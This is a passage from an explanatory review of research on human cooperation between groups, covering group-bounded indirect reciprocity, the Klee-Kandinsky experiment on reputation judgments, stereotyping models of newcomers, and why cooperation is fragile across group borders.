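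Both sets of simulations also used groups of no more than 25 members, so neither shows why several hundred Turkana warriors go on a raid together. The argument that competition between groups explains cooperation on that scale rests mostly on field evidence, such as the Kenyan and New Guinean studies. The explanation based on individual advantage has not yet had a comparable test on that scale.

### Reputation across group borders

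In the combined model, dealings with outsiders hardly affect a player's fitness, and players evolve to be uncooperative towards outsiders. Reputation may also have less influence between groups than within them. The psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and others developed the theory of group-bounded indirect reciprocity, in which people assume that members of their own group share a system of reputation and that outsiders may not be part of it. The theory therefore predicts that people expect more help from insiders and care more about what insiders think of them.

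*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (Tateishi and Imada, 2026) reports better evidence for the first prediction than for the second. In one experiment, a picture of watching eyes made people more generous only towards their own group. In several others, the chance to gain a reputation raised cooperation as much between groups as within them. People also expect both insiders and outsiders to gossip about how they treat members of their own group.

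Tateishi and Imada tested whether people judge members of their own group by stricter rules. They divided 604 Japanese participants into two groups by whether they preferred Klee's or Kandinsky's paintings, then asked them to rate donors in 16 versions of a giving game. Participants rated donors who refused a good recipient lower than donors who refused a bad one, whichever groups were involved. The recipient's reputation affected ratings more within the participant's own group than outside it only when the donor had helped. So people still distinguished between kinds of refusal when outsiders were involved, but this may not hold for groups that have raided each other for generations rather than differing only in their taste in paintings.

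People may also save effort by giving all outsiders the same reputation. If nine in ten members of another group are helpful, judging the whole group by one bad encounter excludes everyone in it, rather than only the one in ten who are unhelpful. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, describe earlier models in which these stereotypes produced favouritism towards insiders. Stereotypes could help or hinder cooperation, depending on how people shared information, and could spread even when they reduced cooperation.

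Wei and colleagues' model has no fixed groups. Rare newcomers sometimes stereotype, which means they ignore a recipient's own reputation and go by the general standing of people who follow the prevailing strategy. With b = 1.5, c = 1 and 2 per cent errors, the number of stable combinations of norm and action rule that involve cooperation rises from 25 to 44 if newcomers stereotype a fifth of the time, and to 60 if they always do. Eight of the additional combinations are nearly as cooperative as the leading eight. The result shows that stereotyping can put newcomers at a disadvantage, but because only newcomers stereotype in the model, it doesn't show what happens when whole populations stereotype each other.

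Van Lange and Bergmann (2026), in *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, draw a similar contrast from decades of cooperation research. Two individuals can reciprocate, feel empathy and come to feel safe with each other. Members of different groups often start with a vague mistrust that makes them favour their own side. When both sides do this, each has evidence for its suspicions, and rivalry over resources or a sense of threat can turn distrust into hostility. Under this account, reputation can make matters worse, because everyone learns that the other group favours its own members.

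Public records may help, because they let people judge a stranger as an individual. The records seemed to work between strangers in van Apeldoorn and Schram's field experiment, but all the participants had joined the same online community, so they may have regarded foreign travellers as insiders.
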